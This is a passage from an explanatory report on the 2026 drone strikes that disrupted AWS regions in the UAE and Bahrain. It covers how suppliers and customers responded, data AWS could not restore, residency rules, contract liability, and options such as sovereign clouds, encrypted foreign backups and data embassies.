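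On the afternoon of 2 March, MongoDB said that databases and backups in Bahrain should still be working and recommended sending extra backup copies to another region. This was good advice, but customers had to act on it early. A customer that changed its backup settings that day could have had copies abroad when the region failed again.

A customer that waited for MongoDB to issue a stronger warning probably waited too long. On 25 March MongoDB still listed only one impaired zone in Bahrain and expected its guidance to stay the same. Thirty hours later it strongly recommended that customers in both countries move their databases immediately. But the same notice ruled out modifying databases in Bahrain, and moving a database is a modification. By 1 April customers also could not restore their Bahraini databases from backups there.

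MongoDB marked the incident as resolved on 3 September, but said that the incident was still going on and that the company wanted to tidy its status page.

Some suppliers did not report moving their systems. AutoRABIT, which makes tools for software developers, wrote in *AWS ME-CENTRAL-1 Region Outage (UAE)* (2026) that it depended on AWS's recovery. AutoRABIT closed the incident on 14 March, almost twelve days after it began, but the closing notice still described the service as disrupted. Cisco's *Service outage in UAE region* (2026), about a security product for AI systems, still reported no change on 12 March. Suppliers that waited caused no legal problem for customers under a strict residency rule, but those customers had no service.

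### Kong's move to Bahrain

Kong had more success at first. Its customers run their own gateways, which pass traffic between programs, and manage them through a central service that Kong runs. Existing gateways kept passing traffic during the outage, but customers could not change the gateways' settings.

At 15:26 UTC on 2 March, Kong expected to finish moving its central service from the UAE to Bahrain within a few hours. Two hours later, it reported that critical AWS services in Bahrain were not responding either. As a stopgap, its engineers set up a read-only copy of customers' settings so that new gateways could start. The AWS services began to respond at about 19:00, and customers could use the main website again by 21:35.

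All of Kong's services were in Bahrain by 05:35 the next morning, though its traffic statistics were several hours behind. On 5 March, two days after Kong had reported that almost everything was working, its engineers found that one set of DNS entries still pointed to the UAE. Customers who used a particular Kong tool had been getting errors since the move.

Kong ran in Bahrain with one zone down for almost three weeks. It reported rising errors late on 23 March, about ten hours after Alkira noticed the second zone failing. Kong had moved all its customers itself during the first failure, but its log doesn't show that it did so again. In April it left customers to migrate to its other regions, with help if they asked for it.

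Other companies' systems also failed later, either at a recovery site or in their home region. XEBO's *Official Service Update* reports that the software company had restored its services at a recovery site in the UAE before the spreading outage disrupted that site too. SadaPay, a Pakistani payment app, had kept running in Bahrain after the first strikes. According to Dawn's *Sadapay says app unavailable after Amazon Web Services disrupted in Bahrain*, the company said that conditions there "worsened" overnight and took down the app for all its users. Crowdfund Insider's *SadaPay Restored After AWS Bahrain Outage* dates the blackout to 25 March. HUM News' *Bahrain strike disrupts AWS, SadaPay restores services after days-long outage* (2026) reported that SadaPay told users on 27 March that everything was working. It is unclear whether SadaPay had left Bahrain by then.

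### How suppliers treated customers under residency rules

Residency rules usually bind a supplier through its customers. A bank remains responsible for its records when MongoDB stores them, and it may pass that duty on to MongoDB in their contract. During the outage, most suppliers let customers decide whether to move their workloads abroad, but they differed in how much help they offered.

| Supplier | What it did or offered | Who chose whether data left the country |
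|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Told customers with replication to switch to their copy | The customer, when it set up replication |
| MongoDB | Suggested foreign regions and helped customers move | The customer |
| fraud.net | Contacted affected UAE clients to arrange a move | Apparently the client |
| Securiti | Moved customers who asked | The customer |
| XEBO | Offered a temporary system in India or Saudi Arabia | The customer |
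| Kong | Moved its whole UAE service to Bahrain | Apparently Kong |

Securiti, which helps others handle personal data lawfully, stored records of people's consent in its UAE systems. On 6 March it offered to back up these records outside the UAE. The outage continued, and by 17 March the company was inviting customers to move their data out "permanently", a much bigger step for a customer whose regulator might tolerate a temporary copy.

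Kong's log has no record of customers being offered a choice about data residency when it moved the service on 2 March, though Kong may have contacted them privately. Kong sold its UAE and Bahraini machines as one "Middle East" region, but under a UAE rule that data must stay in the country, Bahrain counts as abroad, just as Germany does. The move may still have been lawful for most customers, because Kong's central service held settings, user permissions and traffic statistics, which need not include the personal records that pass through a gateway. A Dubai government department would have had more reason to worry, because the emirate's rule covers government data in general.

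None of these suppliers publicly offered to move customers to another company's cloud inside the UAE. Doing so would have met the location rule for many regulated customers, but a supplier that had built its service on Amazon's components could not easily have rebuilt it on Microsoft's or Oracle's in a few days.

### Reports of traffic moving to India and Singapore

The Indian trade magazine CIO Insider published *AWS and Microsoft Azure to Transfer Workloads to India and Singapore* on 9 March 2026. Despite the headline, the article's first sentence says only that the two companies "could" redirect work from Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Oman. The article also says that large cloud providers were urgently seeking capacity in Mumbai, Chennai, Hyderabad and Kochi, particularly for banking customers, but gives no source for this.

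The only expert the article names is Piyush Somani of ESDS, an Indian hosting company that could profit from such a shift. Somani pointed to the two countries' strong undersea cable connections and suggested that even a temporary move might encourage investment. The article names no customer that had moved and gives no figures for traffic or rented capacity.

There is better evidence that India was available as a destination. Kong listed it as one of four alternatives and XEBO offered emergency systems there, but neither has reported how many customers accepted. Mumbai is also only about 1,900 kilometers from Dubai, so a request and its reply take at least 19 milliseconds, well under half the minimum for Frankfurt. Some Gulf workloads very probably moved to India, though nobody has published a figure. The case for Singapore is weaker because it is farther from Dubai than Frankfurt is.

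## Data that could not be restored, and who bears the loss

In late summer 2026, some AWS customers were still waiting for the company to recover data they had stored nowhere else. On 15 September, AWS notified them that it could not recover data from one zone in the UAE or from any of its Bahrain region. Under AWS's standard contract, customers bear most of the resulting cost.

### The notices of 15 September

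Sentivel reproduces both notices. In the UAE, AWS could not restore data and rented machines that existed only in zone mec1-az2. It was still working on the other two zones, mec1-az1 and mec1-az3, and on resources shared across the region. In Bahrain, AWS could not restore anything that existed only in that region, whichever zone it was in.

AWS now counted mec1-az1 among the "affected" zones. In March it had described that zone as operating normally, apart from services that depended on the damaged zones. It did not explain the change. "Affected" may refer only to those dependencies, or the zone may have been damaged since March.

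AWS also wrote that most UAE customers had resumed operations in other regions, by restoring backups or copying out data they could still reach. It said that most Bahrain customers had moved before the second zone failed in April, and that it had since helped those still there when the region failed, using backups "where available" and otherwise "alternative solutions" that it did not describe. Some of these remaining customers evidently had no backup. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) wrongly applied the quoted phrases to most customers in both countries.

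AWS's phrase "most customers" is a weak measure of the damage, because a company can resume operations without recovering all its files. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* noted that AWS had not published how much data was lost or how many customers lost it.

AWS's notices were about customers' data and resources, not about whether its sites would reopen. Some press reports instead described a loss of sites, such as Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), an AFP story that said AWS was unable to restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. AWS wrote that it was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and remained committed to Bahrain in the long term. If it rebuilds a zone, customers will be able to rent machines there again, but this will not bring back their old files.

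AWS does not appear to have updated either notice since. StatusGator, another service that copies status pages, still showed the UAE notice on 8 October, and Sentivel still showed both as the latest on 18 November. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 and one on the UAE "in the coming months". Until then, customers whose data was in the UAE region's shared storage will not know whether they will get it back.

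### Why the loss was wider in Bahrain

A cloud customer's data can be stored in one zone or across the whole region. The disk of a rented machine normally sits in one zone, so a company that keeps its accounts only on that disk loses them if the disk is destroyed. In Alkira's log, mec1-az2 is the first zone to fail on 1 March, so that is where the drone strike started a fire. AWS has not disclosed whether the impact, the fire or the firefighters' water ruined the storage.

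Region-wide services such as S3 spread data over several zones and can do so without keeping a full copy in each. Suppose a service splits a file into two halves, 1011 and 0110, and stores the first in zone A and the second in zone B. In zone C it stores a check block, 1101, which has a 1 wherever the halves differ. If zone A burns down, the service can recover 1011 by comparing the blocks in B and C in the same way. This uses the space of one and a half files instead of the three that full copies would need. But if two zones burn down, the service cannot rebuild the file from the remaining block. AWS's real systems are more complicated, but any design that needs two zones out of three has this limit.

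The strikes also impaired two zones in the UAE, but AWS still hopes to recover the data shared across that region, probably because much of the storage in mec1-az3 survived. Engineers can read an intact disk once power returns, but a burnt disk may be permanently unreadable. AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" ("AZ" means availability zone). This suggests that AWS lost the storage itself in at least two zones there, though it has not published a list of what was destroyed.

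| Where the customer's only copies were | Outcome in the UAE | Outcome in Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| In one zone | Lost if the zone was mec1-az2; AWS is still working on the other two | Lost in any zone |
| Spread across the region's zones | AWS is still working on recovery | Lost |

A customer with a good backup in another region could restore from it in either case.

One part of the data loss in Bahrain remains unexplained. AWS has reported no damage to the third zone there in its public notices, but in its September notice it also wrote off data held only in that zone. The zone may have suffered damage that AWS did not report, or its data may have depended on something shared across the region, such as encryption keys.

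Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in July that they had targeted Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). If the claim is true, this later attack could have destroyed equipment that engineers still hoped to recover. AWS's notice mentions only the damage in March and April.

### Whether residency rules caused the loss

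On 12 March, six months before the notices, Abuwasel warned that a company might lose its data permanently if compliance laws had kept its backups in the region under attack. The obvious case against residency rules is that they keep every copy in the country, so an attack there destroys them all, when without the rules there would have been a copy abroad.

The argument is weak for the loss AWS has announced in the UAE. That loss covers only data held "exclusively" in mec1-az2, and none of the UAE's residency rules stops a customer from keeping a second copy in another UAE zone. A hospital under Abu Dhabi's ban on foreign copies could also have kept a backup on its own premises or with Microsoft in Dubai, which might have saved its records just as a backup in Frankfurt would have. The argument would become much stronger if AWS also could not restore the region's shared storage, because customers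 who had spread their data over all three zones would then lose it too.

A ban on foreign copies could have been decisive in Bahrain, where a customer could keep copies in all three zones and still lose everything. But Bahrain's rules were the looser ones, and customers had three weeks to copy their data out before the next serious disruption. Residency requirements may still explain some of the losses, for example if a security rule or a contract confined a ministry's files to the country, or if a foreign customer had to follow its home country's rules.

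Cost is one alternative explanation. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, a second copy of 40 terabytes costs about $800 a month, plus a transfer charge. That is trivial for a bank, though a small company might decide to save the money. A standby system with its own running machines costs far more. Cost therefore explains a slow recovery better than it explains why a large institution had no foreign backup.

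Some customers may have neglected their backups, or believed AWS was taking care of them. TeleGeography pointed out that remote backups are the customer's responsibility. But AWS said in *Now Open*, its announcement of the Bahrain region's launch, that three zones would enable organizations to meet "business continuity and disaster recovery requirements". A manager who read that in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that three zones were enough.

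Other customers may have been allowed to keep a copy abroad but not done so. A UAE bank may have decided that getting the central bank's approval and its customers' consent was not worth the effort. AWS's outdated compliance page may have deterred a Bahraini bank. Blame is hard to assign in such cases because the rule did not forbid the copy, but the paperwork may have discouraged the bank from making one.

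A term in AWS's contract may also have contributed to the losses. AWS's standard customer agreement (2026) bars the company from moving a customer's data out of the regions the customer has chosen, unless the law or a binding government order requires it. Customers under residency rules need that restriction, but it applies to all customers. On 2 March, for example, AWS could not have copied a furniture shop's files to Ireland on its own initiative, even though no law prohibited it.

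To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what each customer lost, which rules covered it, what other copies existed, and whether the customer had ever asked to keep a copy abroad. The most informative comparison would be within a single company. If an insurer lost claims files that had to stay in the country but had a foreign backup of marketing files that were allowed to leave, the residency rule would probably explain the difference. If it had no foreign backup of either, cost or neglect would be a more likely explanation.

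A comparison between companies would be less reliable, because banks and hospitals probably back up their data more carefully than small shops do, which could hide the effect of the rules. For example, if 12% of regulated customers and 10% of the others had lost data, the rules might seem to have done little harm even if they had done more.

AWS can probably see which accounts copied data to other regions, but not why the rest didn't. Bank supervisors could combine the outsourcing registers with their own records of who had asked for approval. Neither AWS nor any regulator is known to have published such an analysis, and no bank, ministry or hospital in either country is known to have announced a permanent loss. In March, Amazon declined to answer questions from The Stack, a technology news site, beyond its status updates. On the evidence so far, residency rules don't explain the UAE loss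 well, but they may explain part of the loss in Bahrain.

### What AWS's contract provides

The standard agreement is dated 1 June 2026, but a claim over the March strikes would depend on the version in force at the time of the strikes. The June revision seems to matter little, since AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) describes it as concerning customers in Mexico. The main term on backups, which makes customers responsible for backing up their data, was already in a version of the agreement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2017. Banks and governments may have negotiated different terms.

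Under the 2026 agreement, AWS provides its services "as is" and does not promise that data will not be lost. Neither side can claim from the other for lost profits, the unavailability of the service or the value of the customer's data. The agreement caps any other liability at what the customer paid for that service in the 12 months before the liability arose. These limits apply only as far as the law allows.

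Suppose a clinic paid AWS $2,000 a month and needs $400,000 to reconstruct its patient records. Its claim would be capped at $24,000, or 12 months of payments, and AWS would argue that it owes nothing because the claim is for the value of the data. The cap could fall to about $11,000 if the liability arose in September, when AWS gave up on the data, and AWS had charged the clinic nothing since the beginning of March. The previous 12 months would then include only about five and a half months of payments.

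The agreement can also make the customer pay AWS. If the clinic's patients sued AWS over their lost records, the clinic would have to defend AWS and cover AWS's losses as far as the law permits, and the cap would not apply. The clinic also may not deduct its own losses from its bills for the machines it now rents in another region.

The agreement also has a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. Such clauses commonly cover war. AWS may not need the clause for most claims over lost data, because the limits on liability apply whatever caused the loss.

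AWS did give up some revenue. It emailed customers in the UAE region that it was waiving all usage charges there for March, according to an article on longform.social that cites the blogger Cory Quinn's report in The Register. By the end of April it had suspended billing in both regions. Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*, which quotes Ars Technica, put the cost of the March waiver at an estimated $150 million. That is about a third of one percent of the $42.2 billion in second-quarter revenue that Haranas (2026) reports for AWS in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

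Waiving the bill means customers don't pay for machines they could not use, but it does not compensate them for lost data. The charges since March are "suspended", which could mean that AWS has cancelled them or only postponed them. Amazon may recover some of the money through new business. Its shares rose about 3% after the attack, and Abuwasel cited analysts who expected companies to pay for copies in more regions.

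Customers are unlikely to recover their losses elsewhere. Abuwasel pointed out that ordinary property and business-interruption insurance often excludes war. A claim against Iran would also face a precedent from the Spanish-American War, when the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables in 1898. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed the company nothing because cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war. The company's concessions had obliged it to carry Spanish government messages, an arrangement Abuwasel compared to data centers that host both government and private systems.

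### The Dubai judgments of 2017

Abuwasel argued that Gulf courts may be harder on cloud providers than the providers' contracts suggest. The argument is based on a dispute over a private charter flight that was cancelled when Saudi Arabia suddenly closed its airspace during the Yemen war in 2015. Dubai's courts ruled against the operator at all three levels, including the Court of Cassation, the emirate's highest.

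According to Abuwasel, the courts held that the operator had promised to fly the client to the destination, not merely to take reasonable care in trying. They rejected the force majeure defense because the parties had made the contract during a regional war, when military disruption was an expected risk. The Court of Cassation held that the airspace closure had made performance impossible and dissolved the contract, and that the operator had to bear the loss. Abuwasel concluded from this that a cloud company without a specific clause on military disruption would have to refund its customers in full.

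A customer could argue that AWS also knew the risk. Yemen's Houthi movement attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022, and AWS opened its UAE region later that year. An attack arguably should not excuse AWS from performing its contracts if it chose to sell its services within range of such weapons.

The customer could have foreseen the attack too. It chose the region and agreed to be responsible for its own backups. Many customers must also have signed up in peacetime, whereas the charter client booked during a war. A customer who opened an account in Bahrain in 2019 was in a different position from one who did so on 1 March 2026.

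AWS could also argue that, unlike a charter operator who agrees to make a particular flight, it never promised a result. In its agreement, AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers protect their data from loss, which sounds like a duty of care. It also disclaims any promise of uninterrupted service. The agreement replaces all earlier statements about its subject, so a customer would find it hard to rely on the 2019 announcement about disaster recovery. A court might refuse to enforce some of these terms, but the customer would have to persuade it to.

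Even if a court followed the 2017 judgments, customers might gain little. If the court treated the contract as dissolved, AWS would have to return money for services it had not provided, but it has already waived or suspended many of those charges. A customer that had prepaid for a year of server use might have more to recover. To award compensation for lost records, the court would have to find that AWS had breached the contract, and the limits on liability would still apply unless the court set them aside.

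The judgments also have limited reach. UAE courts are not bound by precedent in the way English courts are, and a Dubai ruling has no authority in Bahrain, where AWS wrote off a whole region. If the contract requires disputes to go to a foreign court, as cloud contracts often do, a Gulf judge might never hear the case.

No customer is publicly known to have sued AWS over the lost data. Some may have settled privately or gone to arbitration, which is usually confidential. Others may have read the liability cap and decided that a lawsuit would cost more than they could recover.

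### Records that customers must still keep

A regulated customer's duty to keep records continues even if its provider loses them. If a patient's last procedure in the UAE was in February 2026, the hospital must keep the record until at least February 2051. A UAE bank must always keep its master record in the country. International standards on money laundering also call for banks to keep transaction records for at least five years. AWS's agreement makes the customer responsible for its data and for obeying the laws that apply to it.

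A hospital that kept its only backup in a neighboring zone would have a good defense if it had tested that backup and could show that AWS had lost both copies. The defense would be much weaker for a hospital that had never made a second copy, because the implementing regulations require a retrievable backup.

In either case, the customer would need to work out what was missing, keep AWS's notices as evidence, and rebuild what it could from other sources. A clinic could ask laboratories, insurers and patients, while a bank could use statements and payment network records. The customer may also have to report the loss, because privacy laws on the European model, such as those in the UAE's financial free zones, can treat the loss of personal data as a breach even if nobody has stolen it.

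AWS wrote in both September notices that it had informed "the relevant authorities" and was working with them, but it did not name them. The context suggests that these discussions were about restoring its services. A bank or hospital could not assume that AWS had reported the loss of its records, or that a supervisor had excused the loss. Neither country's regulators are known to have published guidance on how they will treat institutions whose required records were among the data AWS could not restore.

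## Long-term answers: domestic clouds, encrypted copies abroad and data embassies

Once repaired, the damaged data centers would still be within range of the same drones. A Gulf government that wants its banks, hospitals and ministries to keep working through another war can keep their data at home in stronger or more scattered buildings. It can also allow encrypted copies abroad, with the owners holding the keys at home. Or it can set up a data embassy, a data center in a foreign country that agrees to leave the data under the Gulf state's law. The choice depends partly on what the government thinks its residency rules are for.

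### Why regulators want data at home

A supervisor that suspects a bank of hiding losses needs the bank's records quickly, from someone who must hand them over. The CBUAE can demand records held in Abu Dhabi from a company subject to Emirati law, but its access to records in Frankfurt depends on the bank's contract with its cloud provider and on German law. In Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud and data*, the lawyer Marie Chowdhry explained that the CBUAE has long expected sensitive financial data to stay in the UAE "or under effective local control". Chowdhry added that the regulator relies less on contracts when it supervises a domestic cloud.

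Bahrain's central bank does rely on contracts for access to records that banks keep abroad. Two supervisors with similar jobs therefore disagree about whether they can inspect records properly when the machines are in another country.

Regulators may also want to keep records away from foreign courts. The CBUAE does not appear to have published a full argument for this, but its 2021 outsourcing regulation makes customers acknowledge that foreign legal proceedings may give others access to their data. If a Dubai trader's bank kept its records in Virginia and a former business partner sued the trader in the United States, an American judge could order the cloud company to hand over the records without the UAE's consent.

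Storing the records in Dubai only partly prevents this. US law can require an American company to produce data it controls, wherever the machines are, so data in AWS's UAE region was never wholly beyond the reach of American courts. Similarly, if Washington sanctioned a Gulf bank, an American provider would have to stop serving it in Dubai as well as in Virginia. A government that fears either outcome needs a local provider as well as local machines. No Gulf regulator is known to have publicly cited sanctions to defend its residency rules.

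The last argument for domestic hosting is that it gives a government more control in a crisis. A government can post guards at a data center on its own territory, reserve diesel for the generators and order engineers to stay at work, none of which it can do in Ireland. This argument is reasonable for a flood or a cyberattack, but in March the UAE controlled the land around the data centers and still could not keep every drone out of the airspace above them.

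### The case for letting data leave

In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, write that the strikes challenge arguments for "cloud sovereignty based on localisation". An enemy can attack all of a small country at once, but a large cloud company can move its customers' work to other countries. The industry argues that this makes its services more resilient than data centers within a single country can be. Jarnecki and Sylvia support the industry's argument with AWS's advice to its customers, Ukraine's wartime experience and Estonia's data embassy.

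AWS's advice is weak evidence for moving data abroad, because Amazon sells the storage that customers would move to. Ukraine's experience is much stronger evidence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how Russia targeted Ukrainian government data centers with ballistic missiles at the start of the invasion, and how moving data and services helped the state keep working. Much of that move relied on emergency help from large technology companies, because Ukraine had not made its own arrangements beforehand. The Gulf states should not count on improvising in the same way, because AWS's copying tools were impaired within days of the first strike.

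Ukraine's situation also differed from the UAE's. Russia invaded by land, so Ukraine could lose servers to capture as well as to missiles, and a copy in another Ukrainian city might have been in danger too. Iran attacked the UAE from the air and destroyed relatively little of the Gulf's computing. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) cites a count by the research firm DC Byte of 233 data centers in the Gulf, only a handful of which the war had affected by mid-March. Because most of the buildings were still standing, the case for moving data out of the country is weaker than it would be in a longer or heavier war.

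Jarnecki and Sylvia note, against their own case, that after the strikes the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. A government that moves its files from one American company in Dubai to another in Frankfurt gets them out of range of Iran's drones, but still depends on companies that Iran wants to hurt. They also point out that most states don't know in detail which of their critical services depend on which data centers. Without that information, a government cannot decide sensibly what to send abroad or what it can safely keep only at home.

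### The sovereign financial cloud

The UAE had chosen a domestic cloud for its banks before the war. On 25 February 2026, four days before the first strike, the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) announced a sovereign financial cloud in *CBUAE Develops World's First Sovereign Financial Cloud Services* (2026). A sovereign cloud runs inside a country, under that country's legal and administrative control. The CBUAE's partner is Core42, part of the Abu Dhabi AI group G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42.

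The platform is meant for the whole UAE financial sector. According to Varghese's *UAE Central Bank launches world's first sovereign financial cloud platform*, it will run on separate, isolated infrastructure and include tools for data analysis and automation. Banks will be able to manage services from several clouds in one place. The CBUAE promised protection against cyber threats and "continuous availability" of critical services. Core42's interim chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that "Finance runs on digital infrastructure; hence it must be sovereign."

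The plan addresses the concerns about supervision and foreign courts fairly well, because the CBUAE could see banks' operations directly and an American judge would find it harder to command an Emirati operator than Amazon. It protects less against foreign pressure in general, because the UAE depends on the United States for advanced chips. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to those chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. If Washington withdrew that access, a cloud built on American hardware could keep running for a time but would be hard to expand or repair.

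Whether the platform would survive a drone attack depends on how many sites it has and how far apart they are. Neither the CBUAE nor Core42 is known to have disclosed this. Zawya's *CBUAE develops world's first sovereign financial cloud services* calls the infrastructure "centralised", which might mean one building or several under one management.

Suppose five banks each use a different data center, and each building has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a war. There is a 41% chance that at least one bank loses its systems, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. If the banks share one building, the chance that all five lose their systems is 10%. If they share two distant buildings, either of which can run everything, it falls to 1%.

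A shared cloud with two good sites would therefore make each bank safer (1% instead of 10%), but it would make a collapse of the whole banking system more likely than if each bank had made its own arrangements. Many banks would probably accept that trade-off. A central bank should be more hesitant, because customers of one failed bank can often pay through another, but nobody can pay if all the banks are down. An enemy would also probably target both sites, so the real figure would be higher than 1%.

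The arrangement could also blur responsibility. Under the rule on operational risk that took effect in September, a bank answers to the CBUAE for an outage even if a supplier caused it. If the sovereign cloud failed, the CBUAE would be judging banks for a failure of its own platform. Jessa White, another lawyer at Pinsent Masons, wanted responsibility for such incidents divided more clearly among banks, suppliers and supervisors.

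It is unclear how far the project has got. The CBUAE's announcement used the word "develops", though several headlines called it a launch. The Central Bank of the UAE's *CBUAE Governor Convenes CEOs of Banks Operating in the UAE* (2026) reports on a 10 April meeting that reviewed the wider modernization program. It names the new domestic payment card, the instant-payment service and the platform for sharing banking data, but not the cloud. The meeting took place only six weeks after the announcement, so this omission is not evidence of a delay. The CBUAE is not known to have published an opening date, told banks they must use the cloud, or changed the design because of the strikes.

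### Underground and scattered data centers

Six unnamed people told Reuters in September that the UAE government was revising the design of a different project, a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42 is building with American companies. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. Officials were also considering air defenses and blast-resistant concrete, and might put some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

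G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) likewise describes the plans as still under consideration, along with underground facilities at Dubai's new main airport. *When the Cloud Meets the Ground*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory, went further than Reuters' sources and described a shift to "digital bunkers" as already under way.

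Burying a data center is expensive and slow. Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers, says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that building underground costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice the price of building above ground. An underground shelter the size of an average data center might cost $200 million, excluding servers. Hall expected construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary building. A project that began after the March strikes would therefore not be ready before 2029.

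A bunker also needs electricity, cooling and network cables, and parts of these systems have to reach the surface, so an attacker who cannot break the roof may still destroy a substation. Concrete that stops a drone may not stop a larger weapon. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles later hit the damaged site in Bahrain, though AWS has not confirmed that attack.

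*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued that the Gulf states can defend their data centers. By 6 May their air defenses had stopped about 95% of 5,208 drones and 93% of 2,201 ballistic missiles. But 403 weapons still got through, and a few drones knocked out much of AWS's capacity in two countries.

An attacker has to work much harder to destroy four scattered data centers than one. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through and an attacker sends 20 at one site, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sending 20 at each of four sites takes 80 drones, and the chance of reaching all four is only about 17%. This assumes that the drones are independent and that every one that gets through hits its target, so the real numbers would differ. Soliman recommends scattering capacity, along with spare power and cooling, and air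 defenses around the largest sites.

Scattering helps only if the customer keeps copies of its data at more than one site. The AI campus could also concentrate computing in one place. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that its first phase will have enough capacity to connect every UAE government agency and business to the most advanced AI models. The first-phase site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and Iran's armed forces threatened the site in a video in April.

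Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. A customer under a strict residency rule cannot get the same protection by reinforcing data centers at home.

### Encrypted copies abroad

A bank can encrypt its files in Abu Dhabi before it sends a copy to Frankfurt. If the key, a long random number, never leaves the UAE, the copy is useless to the German data center's owner, to a thief, or to a court that orders the owner to hand it over. The bank must hold the key itself, because if the cloud provider manages it, a court may be able to order the provider to unlock the files.

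This protects the content of the files but not the bank's access to them. A foreign court could freeze the copy, or the provider could close the bank's account because of sanctions. The provider can also see how much data the bank stores and when it changes, which might reveal something about the bank in a crisis.

The copy is also only a backup while the key stays at home. To run its payment system in Frankfurt, the bank has to decrypt the data there, because ordinary programs cannot work on encrypted records. Some processors reduce the risk by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside the chip, a technique called confidential computing. The bank would then rely on the chip's maker instead of the data center's owner. In an emergency, it would have to decide whether to stay closed to keep the records secret.

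An attack could also destroy the encryption keys. If a bank keeps its only key in the building that holds its main records, one drone can destroy both and leave the foreign copy unreadable. But keys are easy to duplicate, because a typical key is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper.

A bank can also split a key so that no single holder can use it. If the key is the number 7, the bank chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives three people one point each: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems apply the same idea with much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. The three parts could be kept in Abu Dhabi, Fujairah and the UAE's embassy in Berlin, and the bank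 could lose any one of them and still decrypt its copy.

Encrypting a copy does not necessarily make it legal to store abroad. Abu Dhabi's health standard forbids foreign copies of patient records even if they are encrypted. For UAE banks, the 2021 regulation restricts sharing data from which customers can be identified. A bank could argue that nobody in Frankfurt can identify anyone from encrypted files. A supervisor could reply that the bank still can, and that the consumer protection standards require it to store "all" such data in the UAE. Chowdhry's phrase "effective local control" seems to fit a copy whose key stays in Abu Dhabi, but it is a lawyer's description of what the regulator expects, and the regulation contains no exception in those words. A careful bank would treat the copy as a transfer and seek the CBUAE's approval and its customers' consent.

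In Bahrain the question matters less for banks, because the CBB already lets them store data abroad. But the privacy law's limits on transfers still apply, and encrypting a customer's file may not take it outside that law while the bank holds the key. Neither country's authorities are known to have published a general ruling on encrypted copies.

A regulator could settle the question with a general permission that sets conditions on who holds the encryption keys. The CBUAE's temporary permissions in March show that it can tolerate some data being held abroad. A new body may take up the question for other UAE data. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that in June the government announced a single authority for AI oversight, digital government and data regulation, which answers directly to the cabinet. The authority is not known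 to have changed any residency rule.

### How Estonia's data embassy works

Estonia began to consider storing its most important records abroad after cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), copies of Estonia's land, population and business registers and its official gazette are now in a data center in Betzdorf, Luxembourg.

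Estonia and Luxembourg needed the agreement because diplomatic law did not cover the site. The 1961 Vienna Convention bars a host country's police from entering an embassy without permission. A room of servers in an ordinary data center is not an embassy, so the two states agreed to give it similar protection "in the spirit of the Vienna Convention", a phrase quoted by the Tony Blair Institute. Luxembourg promises not to interfere, to keep the site secure and to preserve Estonia's access. Estonia keeps authority over the data, including its encryption and who may use it.

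Under an ordinary contract, a cloud company in Frankfurt can promise to keep an Emirati ministry's files private, but it must obey a German judge who orders it to disclose them. With a data embassy, the host state itself has promised not to access the data. Luxembourg's police, for example, could not access the Estonian land register without breaking an agreement that their own government had signed.

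The site is mainly for preserving records, which is easier than running a government from abroad. The Tony Blair Institute, which favors such arrangements, distinguishes four levels of ambition: a state can preserve its data, restart its computer systems abroad, continue public services when its own administration is disrupted, or rent computing power that it cannot build at home. Only the first is well established. Bahrain's labour ministry, for example, would have needed the third to pay jobseekers from abroad in March. With a copy of the benefits register, officials would have known whom to pay, but they would still have needed working software, a connection to the banks and somebody with authority to send the money.

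A data embassy protects government data, but most of AWS's regulated customers were not governments. A private bank or hospital would benefit directly only if the agreement covered it. It could still benefit indirectly, as EnterpriseAM's *Can the UAE retain its AI investment darling reputation* explains. A bank with an excellent backup still can't transfer money if the central bank's clearing system is down, so a foreign copy of that system would help every bank.

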